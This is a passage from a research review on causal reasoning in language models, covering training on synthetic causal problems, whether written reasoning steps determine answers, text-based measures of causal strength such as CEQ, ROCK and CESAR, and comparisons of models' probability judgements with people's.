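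Roy and Parbhoo also argue that ordinary fine-tuning can't solve the problem as puzzles grow. Their theorem assumes "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features barely change and it can't reliably separate two answers whose texts are almost identical. Real training doesn't have to be lazy. In their main illustration, a chain and a common cause produce the same list of correlations but need opposite answers. That doesn't fit Corr2Cause, because under the test's rule the same list and claim always have the same answer.

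Their experiments on larger puzzles, with 7 to 24 variables, don't settle the matter, because every correct answer is no and a program that rejected every claim would score 100%. A trained RoBERTa fell to 35% on the largest puzzles, while GLM-5.1 with the system scored 80%.

### Training on artificial causal problems

Training can show whether a model learns something that carries over to questions it hasn't practised, whereas prompting shows what it can do with help. Three studies from 2026 used artificial problems whose correct answers a program can calculate.

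Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on seven types of numerical question about interventions and counterfactuals. After brief training on example solutions, the model scored 51% on CaLM, an existing test. They then compared five ways to continue the training. Imitating more worked solutions raised the score from 51% to 70%, while reinforcement learning, in which the model tried 3,500 questions and was rewarded for correct final answers, raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3, without this training, scored 55%.

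The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built their training questions by copying CaLM's method. Their model wasn't trained on the test questions, but it was trained on questions of the same kind. They didn't test everyday causal commonsense. They did run three mathematics tests, and scores barely changed.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) moved further from the training material. GPT-5 wrote small programs in which variables with meaningless four-letter names affected one another. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to work out what would happen after a change, or what would have happened in a past case had something been different. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers, then trained the model on its own correct solutions. The model had to predict every relevant variable, so it was unlikely to succeed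 by guessing.

On new programs with meaningless names, the model's score rose from 15% to 39%, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5. On programs about medicine, which it had never seen in training, its score rose from 18% to 31%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. About half of the gain carried over to the new subject. The model also improved on medical descriptions in ordinary language and on questions adapted from mathematics problems and published causal networks. These questions supplied the rules, so they don't show whether the model improved at everyday causal judgements.

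Dai and colleagues trained three small models on 66,603 examples with correct solutions from larger models. The examples covered 18 types of question, written as symbols, computer code or stories. On new examples of the same 18 types, the models' scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points.

The researchers also compared their data with Chen and colleagues' training set, CauGym, and with CDCR, a set made from CLadder questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. BBEH and Com² test causal reasoning in everyday situations.

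| Training data | BBEH | Com² | CLadder | CaLM | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.0 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 59.3 | 32.3 |
| CDCR | 43.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 46.3 | 31.8 |
| CauGym | 47.0 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 39.4 |
| Dai and colleagues | 55.2 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 47.7 |

Dai and colleagues' training also improved scores on commonsense tests, but much less than on the practised questions. The average gain across the three models was 6 points on BBEH and 1 point on Com², where Olmo 3 got slightly worse. The BBEH task has only 200 questions, so 6 points is 12 questions. The gain on Corr2Cause is stronger evidence of transfer, because the training included no questions that required inferring a diagram from correlations. Even so, Qwen3-4B remained far behind o3-mini.

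### Did the models learn the test?

The CDCR row shows that training can raise a model's score on one test without improving its causal reasoning in general. Qwen3-4B gained 11 points on CLadder, the source of its training questions, but lost 13 on CaLM and did slightly worse on both commonsense tests.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by changing the CaLM questions, which originally include an instruction naming the required calculation. Without that instruction, the score of the model trained to imitate worked solutions fell from 70% to 40%, which suggests that it had relied on being told which calculation to do. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost only about 3 points. The best of them also scored 86.5% on questions that required adjusting for a confounder. It got the same score on questions with two necessary facts removed, where the right response was to say that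 information was missing.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught more than a link between an instruction and a formula. But the new questions still came from the same source, and a printed training example shows that a model could also gain points by matching errors in the answer key. In the example, an outcome has a 44% chance when traffic congestion is low and a 5% chance when it is high. The question asks whether, in the cases with low congestion, the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The correct answer is no, but the answer key lists yes, based on subtracting 5% from 44% and getting a positive number.

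If CaLM's answer key follows the same subtraction convention, a model can raise its score by learning that convention. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the best trained model scored 90%. The convention can't explain the whole difference, since the trained model also scored higher on the other six types, but the 93.5% score probably overstates how much causal reasoning it learned.

CauGym's modest results in the table don't refute Chen and colleagues either, because Dai and colleagues used it to train models by imitation, not by the reinforcement learning that worked best in the original study. Nobody has yet shown how far the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to everyday questions. Dai and colleagues also show that training on varied questions matters. When they trained Qwen3-4B on only one form of question, it gained 20 points on that form but less than 8 on the other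 two.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model might settle on an answer early and then write steps that merely justify it. Good written reasoning would then be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlation or Causation* by replacing a model's written steps with random ones, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answers got worse. Separately, they added a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the model's answers would depend on the steps and not on the hint.

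Replacing GPT-4's written steps with random ones cut its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 82% to 4%, so the model clearly depended on the steps for that task. Its accuracy on nine-digit addition stayed at 99%, so it hardly depended on them there.

Ordinary models showed the ideal pattern in 30% of model-task combinations, and reasoning models in 63%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning, showed it on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions showed it on three of six. One of these smaller models was more accurate than a comparable ordinary model but showed the ideal pattern equally often, so better answers did not always mean that the steps mattered more.

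The classification is fairly generous. On a logic test called LogiQA, random steps lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy only from 81% to 74%, yet this counted as the ideal pattern because the drop was statistically significant. The drop may have been small partly because DeepSeek-R1 writes a long private draft before its final explanation. Fu and colleagues replaced only one of the two, so the model could often still find the solution in the other.

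All these tasks were mathematics or logic, so the percentages don't transfer directly to causal questions. A long Corr2Cause puzzle seems closer to multiplication than to addition for GPT-4, since a solver has to track many intermediate results, but testing this would require replacing the steps in such a puzzle.

Dai and colleagues provide some evidence that causal training can strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning steps and its answer. Their test alters the reasoning partway through and checks whether the rest changes coherently. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B passed 31% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. It also improved on legal questions (75% to 87%) and on questions about tables (77% to 92%). The model was trained by imitation, which had done little for the models Fu and colleagues studied, so the content of the training may matter as well as the method.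 A model can pass this test by following a planted mistake to a wrong conclusion, so a higher score means that the steps influence the answer more, not that the answer is right more often.

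## Measures of causal strength computed from text

Measures of causal strength quantify how much a cause matters, which a right-or-wrong label does not show. The best-known formulas come from philosophy, statistics and psychology, and require probabilities that researchers normally get by counting cases. Language researchers have tried to get similar numbers from text by counting words or using small language models.

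### Five formulas and one example

A gardener picks a quarter of her plants at random and leaves them without water for a week. Of these plants, 60% wilt, compared with 20% of the others, so 30% of all her plants wilt. If C is the lack of water, E is wilting and ¬ means "not", then P(C) = 0.25, P(E|C) = 0.6, P(E|¬C) = 0.2 and P(E) = 0.3. Five measures of strength give these results:

- Suppes: P(E|C) − P(E) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30
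- Eells: P(E|C) − P(E|¬C) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40
- Good: ln[(1 − P(E|¬C)) / (1 − P(E|C))] = ln(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69
- Cheng's causal power: [P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)] / [1 − P(E|¬C)] = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.50
- Interventional probability: P(E|do(C)) = 0.60

The philosopher Patrick Suppes compared the effect's probability given the cause with its overall probability. The overall probability includes cases where the cause is present, so the score depends on how common the cause is. If the gardener left 90% of her plants dry, 56% of all her plants would wilt and the score would drop to 0.04, even though going without water would harm each plant just as much. The philosopher Ellery Eells's measure avoids this by comparing the effect's probability given the cause with its probability when the cause is absent.

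The psychologist Patricia Cheng's causal power is calculated only among the 80% of plants that would stay healthy with water. Half of them wilt without it, so the causal power is 0.50. This reading assumes that a lack of water never saves a plant and that it acts independently of other causes of wilting, such as disease. The statistician I. J. Good's measure equals −ln(1 − causal power), so the two measures always rank causes in the same order. Good's scores for two causes can also be added together when the causes act independently.

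Eells's measure and Cheng's causal power can give different values for the same probabilities, so a strength of 0.3 means little unless we know which formula produced it. In the street example, a banana peel raises the chance of a fall from 1% to 31% on a dry road and from 10% to 40% on a wet one. Eells's measure is 0.30 in both cases. Causal power is 0.30 on the dry road but 0.33 on the wet one, because fewer walkers would have stayed upright there without the peel.

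The interventional probability doesn't depend on how often the effect occurs without the cause, so it would still be 0.60 if 60% of the watered plants wilted too. Subtracting P(E|do(¬C)) adds that comparison. Here this gives 0.40, the same as Eells's measure, because the gardener chose the plants at random. In their 2024 survey, Cui and colleagues list Pearl's measure as P(E|C), which is an ordinary observed probability. Leaving out the "do" matters whenever there is a confounder.

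### A high score without any effect

Suppose the air pressure is low on 30% of days. A barometer falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The barometer falls on 34% of all days, and on 27 out of every 34 of these days the pressure really is low. The chance of a storm is then:

P(storm | barometer falls) = 27/34 × 0.8 + 7/34 × 0.1 = 0.66

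P(storm | barometer does not fall) = 3/66 × 0.8 + 63/66 × 0.1 = 0.13

Eells's measure, calculated from the two unrounded probabilities, gives 0.52. But if someone pushes the needle down or holds it up by hand, the air pressure stays as it was, and the chance of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 in both cases.

| Measure | Lack of water and wilting | Falling barometer and storm |
|---|---|---|
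| Suppes | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Eells | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Good | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Cheng | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Difference under intervention | 0.40 | 0 |

The barometer has no effect on storms, yet it scores higher than a real cause on all four measures that use observed probabilities. Cheng's theory excludes such cases because it requires the other causes to be independent of the one being measured, but a user who applies the formula anyway can't tell from the result that this requirement was violated.

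Comparing days with the same air pressure solves this problem. The chance of a storm is 80% on low-pressure days and 10% on other days, regardless of the barometer. The survey includes a rule, which it credits to the philosopher John Dupré, that makes this comparison within each background condition and then averages the probabilities, weighted by how common each condition is. With air pressure as the background condition, the average chance of a storm is 31% regardless of the barometer, so the barometer's measured effect is zero.

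Somebody still has to choose the right background conditions, because the probabilities alone aren't enough to identify them. Leaving out air pressure brings the false effect back. Including too many conditions can also hide a real effect. If the gardener compared only plants with equally dry soil, watering would seem to make no difference, because it works by wetting the soil.

Probability-raising also doesn't show which event is the cause. Half of the wilted plants went without water, compared with 14% of the healthy ones, so Eells's measure gives a strength of 0.36 for the false claim that wilting causes a lack of water.

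### What would have happened without the cause?

The gardener can estimate P(E|¬C) by counting how many watered plants wilt. Estimating it for an event described in a sentence is much harder, partly because nobody can list everything that "not C" covers.

In *COLA*, Wang, Do and colleagues (2023) count any event that could plausibly have led to a different outcome as an alternative, not only the negation of the original event. In their example, "Emma felt hungry", the alternatives include Emma not feeling hungry, Emma feeling happy, and someone else feeling hungry.

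The measured strength of a cause can depend heavily on the alternatives we compare it with. On a dry road, 31% of walkers who meet a peel fall, compared with 1% on bare pavement, so the peel's strength is 0.30. Suppose half of the alternatives we list replace the peel with a patch of ice, on which 60% of walkers fall, and the other half leave the pavement bare. The comparison figure becomes 30.5%, and the peel's strength drops to almost zero, even though walkers who meet the peel fall as often as before.

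Counting stories would also give the wrong mix of alternatives, because people write about the time they slipped and rarely about the thousands of walks on which nothing happened.

### Counting words in causal sentences

One way to avoid estimating P(E|¬C) is to look at how writers describe causes. Luo, Sha and colleagues, in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (2016), searched about 1.6 billion web pages for 53 causal phrases, such as "A leads to B" and "B because A". Their program paired every content word on the cause side with every content word on the effect side. From a sentence about a storm that caused a tremendous amount of damage on beaches, it recorded storm–damage, but also storm–tremendous and storm–beach. With 62.7 million distinct pairs, the researchers expected the real links to stand out from the accidental ones.

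A strength score for two sentences then takes two steps. The program first calculates a score for each word pair, dividing by the frequency of each word so that common words don't dominate. It then adds up the scores of all pairs between the sentences and divides by the total number of words. In the version that Du and colleagues later used with e-CARE, the formulas are:

word strength(i, j) = Count(i, j) / [Count(i) × Count(j)^0.66]

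sentence strength(C, E) = sum of all word strengths / (words in C + words in E)

Du and colleagues used the strength score to grade explanations. In one of their examples, Tom heats a copper block while holding it and burns his fingers. Adding a good explanation, such as the fact that copper conducts heat well, to the cause or the effect should raise the score. They named the increase the Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ) score, and later papers also use that name for the strength score itself.

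Du and colleagues assumed that every valid causal fact has a true strength of 1. Strength in their sense is closer to how believable a causal claim is, which differs from strength in the gardener's formulas. We can be certain that a lack of water makes plants wilt and still find that it raises the risk of wilting by only 40 percentage points.

On the 500 COPA test questions, Luo and colleagues' program scored 70.2%, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method. The same kind of formula scored at most 64.8% when they applied it to words that merely occurred near each other on the web, so the causal phrases were informative. The phrases also helped show which word was the cause, which probability-raising cannot do. The program correctly identified the cause in 80% of 894 word pairs that people had labelled as cause and effect, such as wine and headache.

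A program that scores 70% on COPA by counting words is a useful baseline for language models. It adds up stored causal associations and does no causal reasoning. Llama 2 7B scored only five points higher in experiments by Chi and colleagues.

CEQ scored only 57.8% on COPA in a later comparison, which its formula may partly explain. Luo and colleagues combined two word scores, which they called necessity and sufficiency. (Both are ratios of word counts and differ from the counterfactual probabilities of the same names.) They got their best results when they relied entirely or almost entirely on necessity, but CEQ uses the sufficiency formula.

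### Event order and matched comparisons

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ROCK*, tried to deal with both confounders and the missing comparison. They treated a causal question as an observational study, in which researchers compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. Their example is whether entering a restaurant made Alice order a pizza. ROCK takes four steps:

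1. Sample events that might have happened before the cause. Alice may have felt hungry, for instance.
2. Generate alternatives to the cause, such as Alice entering a library.
3. Keep only the alternatives that are about as likely as the cause to follow the earlier events.
4. Score how well the cause fits as an event before the effect, and subtract the average score of the remaining alternatives.

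If f(A, E) is the score for A happening before E, the measure is:

strength(C, E) = f(C, E) − average of f(A, E) over the matched alternatives A

In principle, the third step can remove a confounder. In the barometer example, one earlier event would be a drop in air pressure. "The barometer rose" is a poor match because it rarely follows such a drop. "The swallows flew low" might be a good match if swallows fly low in such weather. Storms would then follow low-flying swallows about as often as they follow a falling barometer, so the difference would correctly be close to zero. But this works only if the language model happens to generate a drop in air pressure, or something that accompanies it, as an earlier event.

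The scores for event order come from a small language model that fills in a missing word between two sentences. COLA, which follows the same approach, averages how strongly the model predicts "before" with the cause first and "after" with the effect first. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting difference an average treatment effect, but a trial would measure a different quantity. Wang and colleagues define the quantity behind the score as the probability that both events happen in that order. For the gardener, the probability of no water followed by wilting is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the probability of water followed by wilting is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The difference would be zero, although a lack of water triples the risk. The language model's score also differs from this probability, because it measures how well a connecting word fits between two sentences.

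COLA extends the method to account for the rest of the story. If Emma made a steak, we would normally guess that she was hungry, but if the story mentions that she is a chef at a steakhouse, she was probably doing her job. COLA samples earlier events for several points in the story instead of one, so it has a more varied set of events to match on.

To test it, Wang and colleagues had crowd workers judge which events in five-event stories caused the last one. This gave 1,360 event pairs, half of them for testing. The program received the number of causes in each story, so random choices scored 59%. ROCK scored 61–66% and COLA 67–70%, depending on the language model they used. On a sample of 120 pairs, COLA scored 80% and the version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 76%, a difference of five pairs.

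Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version of COLA | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| Event order only, no alternatives | 60.3% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| All alternatives, without matching | 57.7% | 58.5% | 55.9% |

Without matching, all three versions did slightly worse than random choices and worse than versions that made no comparison, so using a badly chosen P(E|¬C) can be worse than leaving it out. The best results came from very strict matching, which rejects most alternatives that differ noticeably from the cause.

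### Trained word embeddings

Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, introduced a third kind of measure, called CESAR. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Cui and colleagues trained BERT so that words such as "fire" and "burns", which often appear as cause and effect, get strongly associated embeddings. The strength formula is:

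strength(C, E) = sum over all pairs of a(i, j) × |cos(c_i, e_j)|

Here c_i and e_j are the embeddings of a word in the cause and a word in the effect. The cosine measures how closely their directions agree, and the bars denote its absolute value. The attention weights a(i, j) determine how much each pair counts, and they add up to 1. The CESAR score is therefore a weighted average, so it doesn't automatically increase with the length of the text.

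CESAR gives a causal strength of 0.72 for "Fire starts" and "House burns", but 0.25 when the first sentence is changed to "Fire does not start". The words "fire" and "burns" are strongly associated in both cases, but with the negation, the attention shifts to other word pairs. Luo and colleagues' method would have trouble with this distinction because it discards function words such as "not".

These numbers look like probabilities, but they reflect targets that the researchers chose for training. Cui and colleagues trained CESAR on 68,220 examples built from e-CARE and gave each example one of four target strengths:

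- 0.7 for a true cause and effect
- 1.0 for the same pair with e-CARE's explanation added to the cause
- 0.2 for the pair with the opposite of that explanation, written by ChatGPT
- 0.0 for two events with no causal link

The scores for the two fires are close to the targets for an ordinary causal pair and for a pair with a contradicting statement, so CESAR may mostly be sorting texts into these four groups. A score of 0.72 does not mean that a fire burns down the house 72% of the time, and e-CARE has no data on how often its effects follow their causes.

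### What happens when someone adds a fact?

Causal links are defeasible, meaning that further information can weaken or cancel them. Cui and colleagues built the δ-CAUSAL dataset to test whether strength measures respond correctly to supporters and defeaters. It has 11,245 items, each with a cause, an effect, one supporter and one defeater, and covers 8,080 different cause-effect pairs.

Crowd workers wrote the items about ten subjects, including health, politics and sports. The effect had to come months to centuries after the cause, since a longer gap leaves more room for something to intervene. The workers kept repeating the same ideas, such as exercise leading to weight loss, so the researchers gave them keywords generated by GPT-3.5. Other workers checked the items. In a sample of 200, three language researchers judged about 95% of the causal pairs, 93% of the supporters and 95% of the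 defeaters to be valid.

In one example from the workers' instructions, a soccer team receives a lot of funding and wins the league years later. The supporter is that money lets a team hire excellent coaches and players. The defeater is that corruption wastes the funding within months.

A measure is correct on a supporter if adding the supporter to the cause raises the strength score, and correct on a defeater if adding the defeater lowers it. The table also shows each measure's accuracy on COPA.

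| Measure | Supporters right | Defeaters right | Average of the two | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEQ | 83.1% | 17.5% | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| ROCK | 32.5% | 68.6% | 50.6% | 63.2% |
| CESAR | 84.6% | 75.8% | 80.2% | 70.7% |

CEQ and ROCK cannot tell supporters from defeaters. CEQ rose for 83.1% of supporters and 82.5% of defeaters, while ROCK fell for 67.5% of supporters and 68.6% of defeaters. Because CEQ usually rises and ROCK usually falls whichever kind of sentence is added, CEQ seems good at supporters and ROCK fairly good at defeaters, but averaged over both kinds, each is only about as accurate as chance. CESAR does distinguish the two kinds, rising for 84.6% of supporters and only about 24% of defeaters.

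Cui and colleagues summarise the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. It is 38.1% for CEQ, 47.2% for ROCK and 80.1% for CESAR. The 69.7% improvement they report is CESAR's relative gain over ROCK. CEQ and ROCK are better described as uninformative, although their low geometric means make them look worse than guessing.

### Right on COPA, wrong when the facts change

Adding a sentence to the cause nearly always raises the CEQ score, because the formula adds up the strengths of all word pairs but divides only by the number of words. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of words.

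Suppose the cause is that rain soaked a busy street, and the possible effects are that a passing cyclist slipped badly or waved cheerfully. If we ignore small words, each sentence has four words, so there are 16 pairs between the cause and either effect. Let the pairs have an average strength of 0.4 for slipping and 0.2 for waving (both figures are invented). The scores are:

Slipped: 16 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.80

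Waved: 16 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.40

CEQ picks the right effect. Now add the defeater that workers spread gritty sand. It has four more words, and their 16 pairs with the words about slipping have an average strength of only 0.3. The new score is:

Slipped, with sand: (16 × 0.4 + 16 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.93

The sand should make a slip less likely, but the score rises. When the cause and the effect are equally long, added words raise the score if their average link to the effect is more than half as strong as the original words' average link. Most defeaters probably pass this threshold, because a sentence has to be about the same subject to undermine the effect. Luo and colleagues considered earlier formulas that divide by the number of word pairs, which would have set a higher threshold, but preferred to divide by the number of words.

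This flaw has little effect on COPA results. The two alternatives share a premise and usually have similar lengths, so any tendency to favour longer texts affects them about equally. To see the flaw directly, one can add a sentence to one cause and compare the scores before and after.

Text length may also help explain why ROCK's score tends to fall. ROCK generates alternatives by changing the text of the cause. When the cause has two sentences instead of one, a small change leaves more of the text the same, so the alternatives may score nearly as high as the original, and subtracting their scores leaves a smaller result. ROCK scored above chance on COPA but gave no useful information about whether a new fact helped or hindered the effect. A good COPA score is therefore weak evidence that a measure, or a language model, will revise its answer correctly.

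### What a supporter strengthens

δ-CAUSAL itself leaves some room for disagreement about what counts as a supporter. The rule treats the added sentence as part of the cause and compares how strongly the two versions lead to the effect. This is close to checking whether P(E|C) goes up, but a higher P(E|C) doesn't always mean that the original cause makes more difference.

A wet road would count as a supporter for a walker who steps on a peel, because it raises the risk of a fall from 31% to 40%. But the peel adds 30 percentage points whether or not the road is wet, so Eells's measure of the peel's causal strength stays the same. Other supporters, such as the statement about hiring good coaches, explain how the cause works but add nothing readers did not already assume. They may make people more confident in the link without making the effect more likely.

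The dataset also tests these quantitative measures only qualitatively, because it records just the direction of each change. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how much a supporter or defeater should move the score. A measure that lowers the strength by 0.01 for both a minor setback and a complete disaster would get both items right.

### Where CESAR's advantage came from

CESAR did not train on δ-CAUSAL, so its result shows that what it learned carried over to new sentences. But it did train on a very similar task. Its training examples taught it to raise the score for an explanation and lower it for the opposite of an explanation, while CEQ and ROCK had no such training. Cui and colleagues retrained CESAR with parts of the data missing and tested each version on 500 items:

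| Training data | Supporters right | Defeaters right |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of example | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Only true and false causal pairs | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Explanations but no opposites | 89.0% | 24.4% |

Without the opposites, CESAR behaved much like CEQ and raised the score for nearly everything. Its ability to recognise defeaters came mainly from the sentences ChatGPT wrote. Training on causal pairs alone gave 64% on both kinds, which is better than chance and suggests that BERT's embeddings also contribute.

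Some of ChatGPT's opposites were poor. It often just inserted "not", despite instructions to avoid simple negation. Sometimes it negated a sentence twice, so that "Attempts yield results" became "Not attempting ensures no results", which agrees with the original. Cui and colleagues think such errors made CESAR worse at defeaters than at supporters. The frequent use of "not" could also have taught CESAR a shortcut: lowering the score for negative words, whatever they refer to. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation if δ-CAUSAL's defeaters resemble the workers' examples, such as an artist who is lazy and rests on his laurels. Comparing defeaters with and without negative words would show how much the shortcut matters.

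### Asking current models for the numbers

CEQ, ROCK and CESAR all rely on word counts or on language models far smaller than today's. Researchers now more often prompt a large model for a judgement than compute a score from its embeddings. In their September 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues still use CRAB, a 2023 benchmark, as their main example of a test of causal strength. CRAB's makers built it because people judge some causes to be stronger than others. Zhao and colleagues call for harder tests with long causal chains and several causes of different strengths.

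A large language model could supply the probabilities that the older formulas need. Nafar and Venable (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked language models for the conditional probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. The models' answers were better than random guesses, uniform guesses, and estimates based on the models' next-word probabilities.

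P(E|C) and P(E|¬C) from such answers are enough to calculate the measures of Eells, Good or Cheng. But the method only estimates the strength of links that the networks' designers had already chosen. In a network for the barometer example, the storm's table would depend only on air pressure, so nobody would ask the model about storms and barometers. A model may also have seen some of the published networks in training, as gpt-5-nano apparently had with the "Asia" network.

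Asking a model has an advantage over counting words because a question can describe an intervention. We can ask how likely a storm is when the barometer falls, and how likely it is when someone pushes the needle down. A model that understands the difference should give a high probability for the first and the ordinary chance of a storm for the second. Both answers might still come from memory, since the barometer is a textbook example.

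Researchers can also study how a model judges causal strength without asking for probabilities. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui and colleagues had models rank supporters and defeaters they had written themselves. This method needs no answer key, but a model could be consistently wrong. In *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, Cui and colleagues instead had people judge the supporters and defeaters that GPT-3.5 wrote. They found that 88.2% of its supporters and 83.8% of its defeaters were valid, compared with 92.7% and 94.5% of those written by crowd workers. GPT-3.5 sometimes denied the effect instead of giving a reason to doubt it.

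Another approach is to collect a model's judgements about many related situations and calculate which causal strengths would best explain them. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) reports that strengths calculated this way were generally much larger for language models than for people.

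## Models' probability judgements compared with people's

Hanna Dettki and colleagues asked language models a set of causal questions that psychologists had already asked people, so the models' answers can be compared with people's.

### Eleven questions about two causes

The questions come from a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. They taught 48 students at New York University about small invented worlds in which two causes share one effect (a collider). In a sociology version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Other versions were about the weather or the economy. The students probably knew little about these subjects. To further limit the influence of prior knowledge, Rehder and Waldmann varied the directions of the causal relationships, so that some students read that high urbanisation causes low mobility.

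The students then answered 11 questions on a slider from 0 to 100. For example, they rated how likely a society with high mobility and normal interest in religion was to be highly urbanised. They were not told how common high urbanisation is, how often it raises mobility, or how often mobility is high for other reasons, so no question has a single correct answer. Researchers instead look at the pattern across all 11 answers.

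To describe a consistent pattern, they often use a formula called the noisy-OR:

P(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1)^C1 × (1 − m2)^C2

C1 and C2 each equal 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The background, b, is the chance that the effect occurs with neither cause present. The strengths, m1 and m2, correspond to Cheng's causal power. In the formula, the effect is absent only if neither the background nor any cause that is present produces it.

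Suppose the background is 0.1, both strengths are 0.8, and each cause is present half the time, independently of the other. The effect then occurs with probability 0.1 if neither cause is present, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 if one is, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 if both are. When we know that the effect occurred, the chance that the first cause is present depends on the second:

Second cause absent: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89

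Second cause present: 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54

The difference of 0.35 measures explaining away. If we know the effect occurred, learning that the second cause is present makes the first less likely, because we need it less to explain the effect. In the same way, a wet road made a peel less likely among fallen walkers. If we don't know whether the effect occurred, the probability of the first cause is 0.5 whether or not the second is present.

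The table gives the answers to all 11 questions for this example and for two other sets of assumptions. Each cause is still present half the time.

| What we know | What we judge | Background 10%, strengths 80% | Background 1%, strengths 99% | Background 40%, strengths 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause present | Effect | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| One cause present | Effect | 82% | 99% | 70% |
| Both causes present | Effect | 96% | 100% | 85% |
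| Other cause present | Cause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Other cause absent | Cause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect and other cause present | Cause | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| Effect present | Cause | 66% | 67% | 58% |
| Effect present, other cause absent | Cause | 89% | 99% | 64% |
| Effect absent, other cause present | Cause | 17% | 1% | 33% |
| Effect absent | Cause | 17% | 1% | 33% |
| Effect and other cause absent | Cause | 17% | 1% | 33% |

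### Where people depart from the pattern

The students' explaining away was only about 0.09. This matches the 9-point difference in the last column, so it would be correct for someone who made those assumptions, although psychologists usually call such weak explaining away a bias. A low figure shows an error only if the person's other answers imply stronger causes or a lower background rate.

The students also judged one cause to be more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect, which psychologists call a Markov violation. This error is harder to excuse because the two answers are equal in every column. A student might believe that urbanisation and low interest in religion go together in real life, but reversing the directions should cancel this out across the group, and Rehder and Waldmann found that the reversal had no significant effect.

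One theory is that people imagine a few possible cases, starting with those in which everything is present or everything is absent. If they stop early, these cases get too much weight, so the two causes seem correlated. A model of this process fitted the students' answers better than the causal network alone, and it fitted best when it assumed that they stopped after about four steps.

### Four models in 2025

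*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* compared the students with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four models judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. GPT-3.5 violated independence even more than the students did, but the other three answered about 50 whether or not the other cause was present.

The models were less consistent at explaining away. Once the effect is known to have occurred, belief in one cause should fall on learning that the other is present and rise on learning that it is absent. None of the four models fully showed both changes. Gemini's answer fell clearly when the other cause was present but rose by less than 2 points when it was absent. Claude's rose strongly when the other cause was absent, but it also rose when the other cause was present, when it should have fallen. GPT-4o's rose strongly when the other cause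 was absent but fell only weakly when it was present.

The researchers then fitted a causal network to the answers, using a slightly different formula from the noisy-OR. The correlation between the network's predictions and the answers was 0.83–0.88 for the three better models, about 0.77 for the students and 0.50–0.56 for GPT-3.5. On this measure, the better models were more consistent than the students. The models received each question in a separate prompt, so they could not check one answer against another, while the students answered all 11 in one session with a diagram of the causes on the screen.

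An earlier version of *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* reached different conclusions. Gemini failed to explain away, and its answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the students', compared with 0.76 in the published version. The earlier version also concluded that models drew on their knowledge of economics, sociology and the weather, which the published results don't support. Its sample prompt differs from the published one in at least two ways. It explains why each cause has its effect, and it describes a society without high urbanisation as having "low" rather than "normal" urbanisation. The Gemini model may also have changed. Either way, results for a single model on this task can be fragile.

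### More than 20 models

In a larger comparison, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models and fitted the noisy-OR to their answers. Most models explained away much more than people did, and most respected the independence of the causes. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short report on the same project, covers 30 models, including versions of GPT-5 with different settings. Of these, 27 explained away at least somewhat, and 24 did so more than people. Eight violated independence when they had to answer with a number immediately.

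To check that the network captured more than the answers used to fit it, the researchers fitted it to the answers to ten questions and predicted the eleventh. The score was 0.937 for people, 0.933 for the median model and up to 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means perfect prediction. The typical model was therefore about as consistent as people. The apparent conflict with the 2025 result may arise because that study fitted a separate network to each student, while the later one apparently treated the students as one group, which would average out individual quirks.

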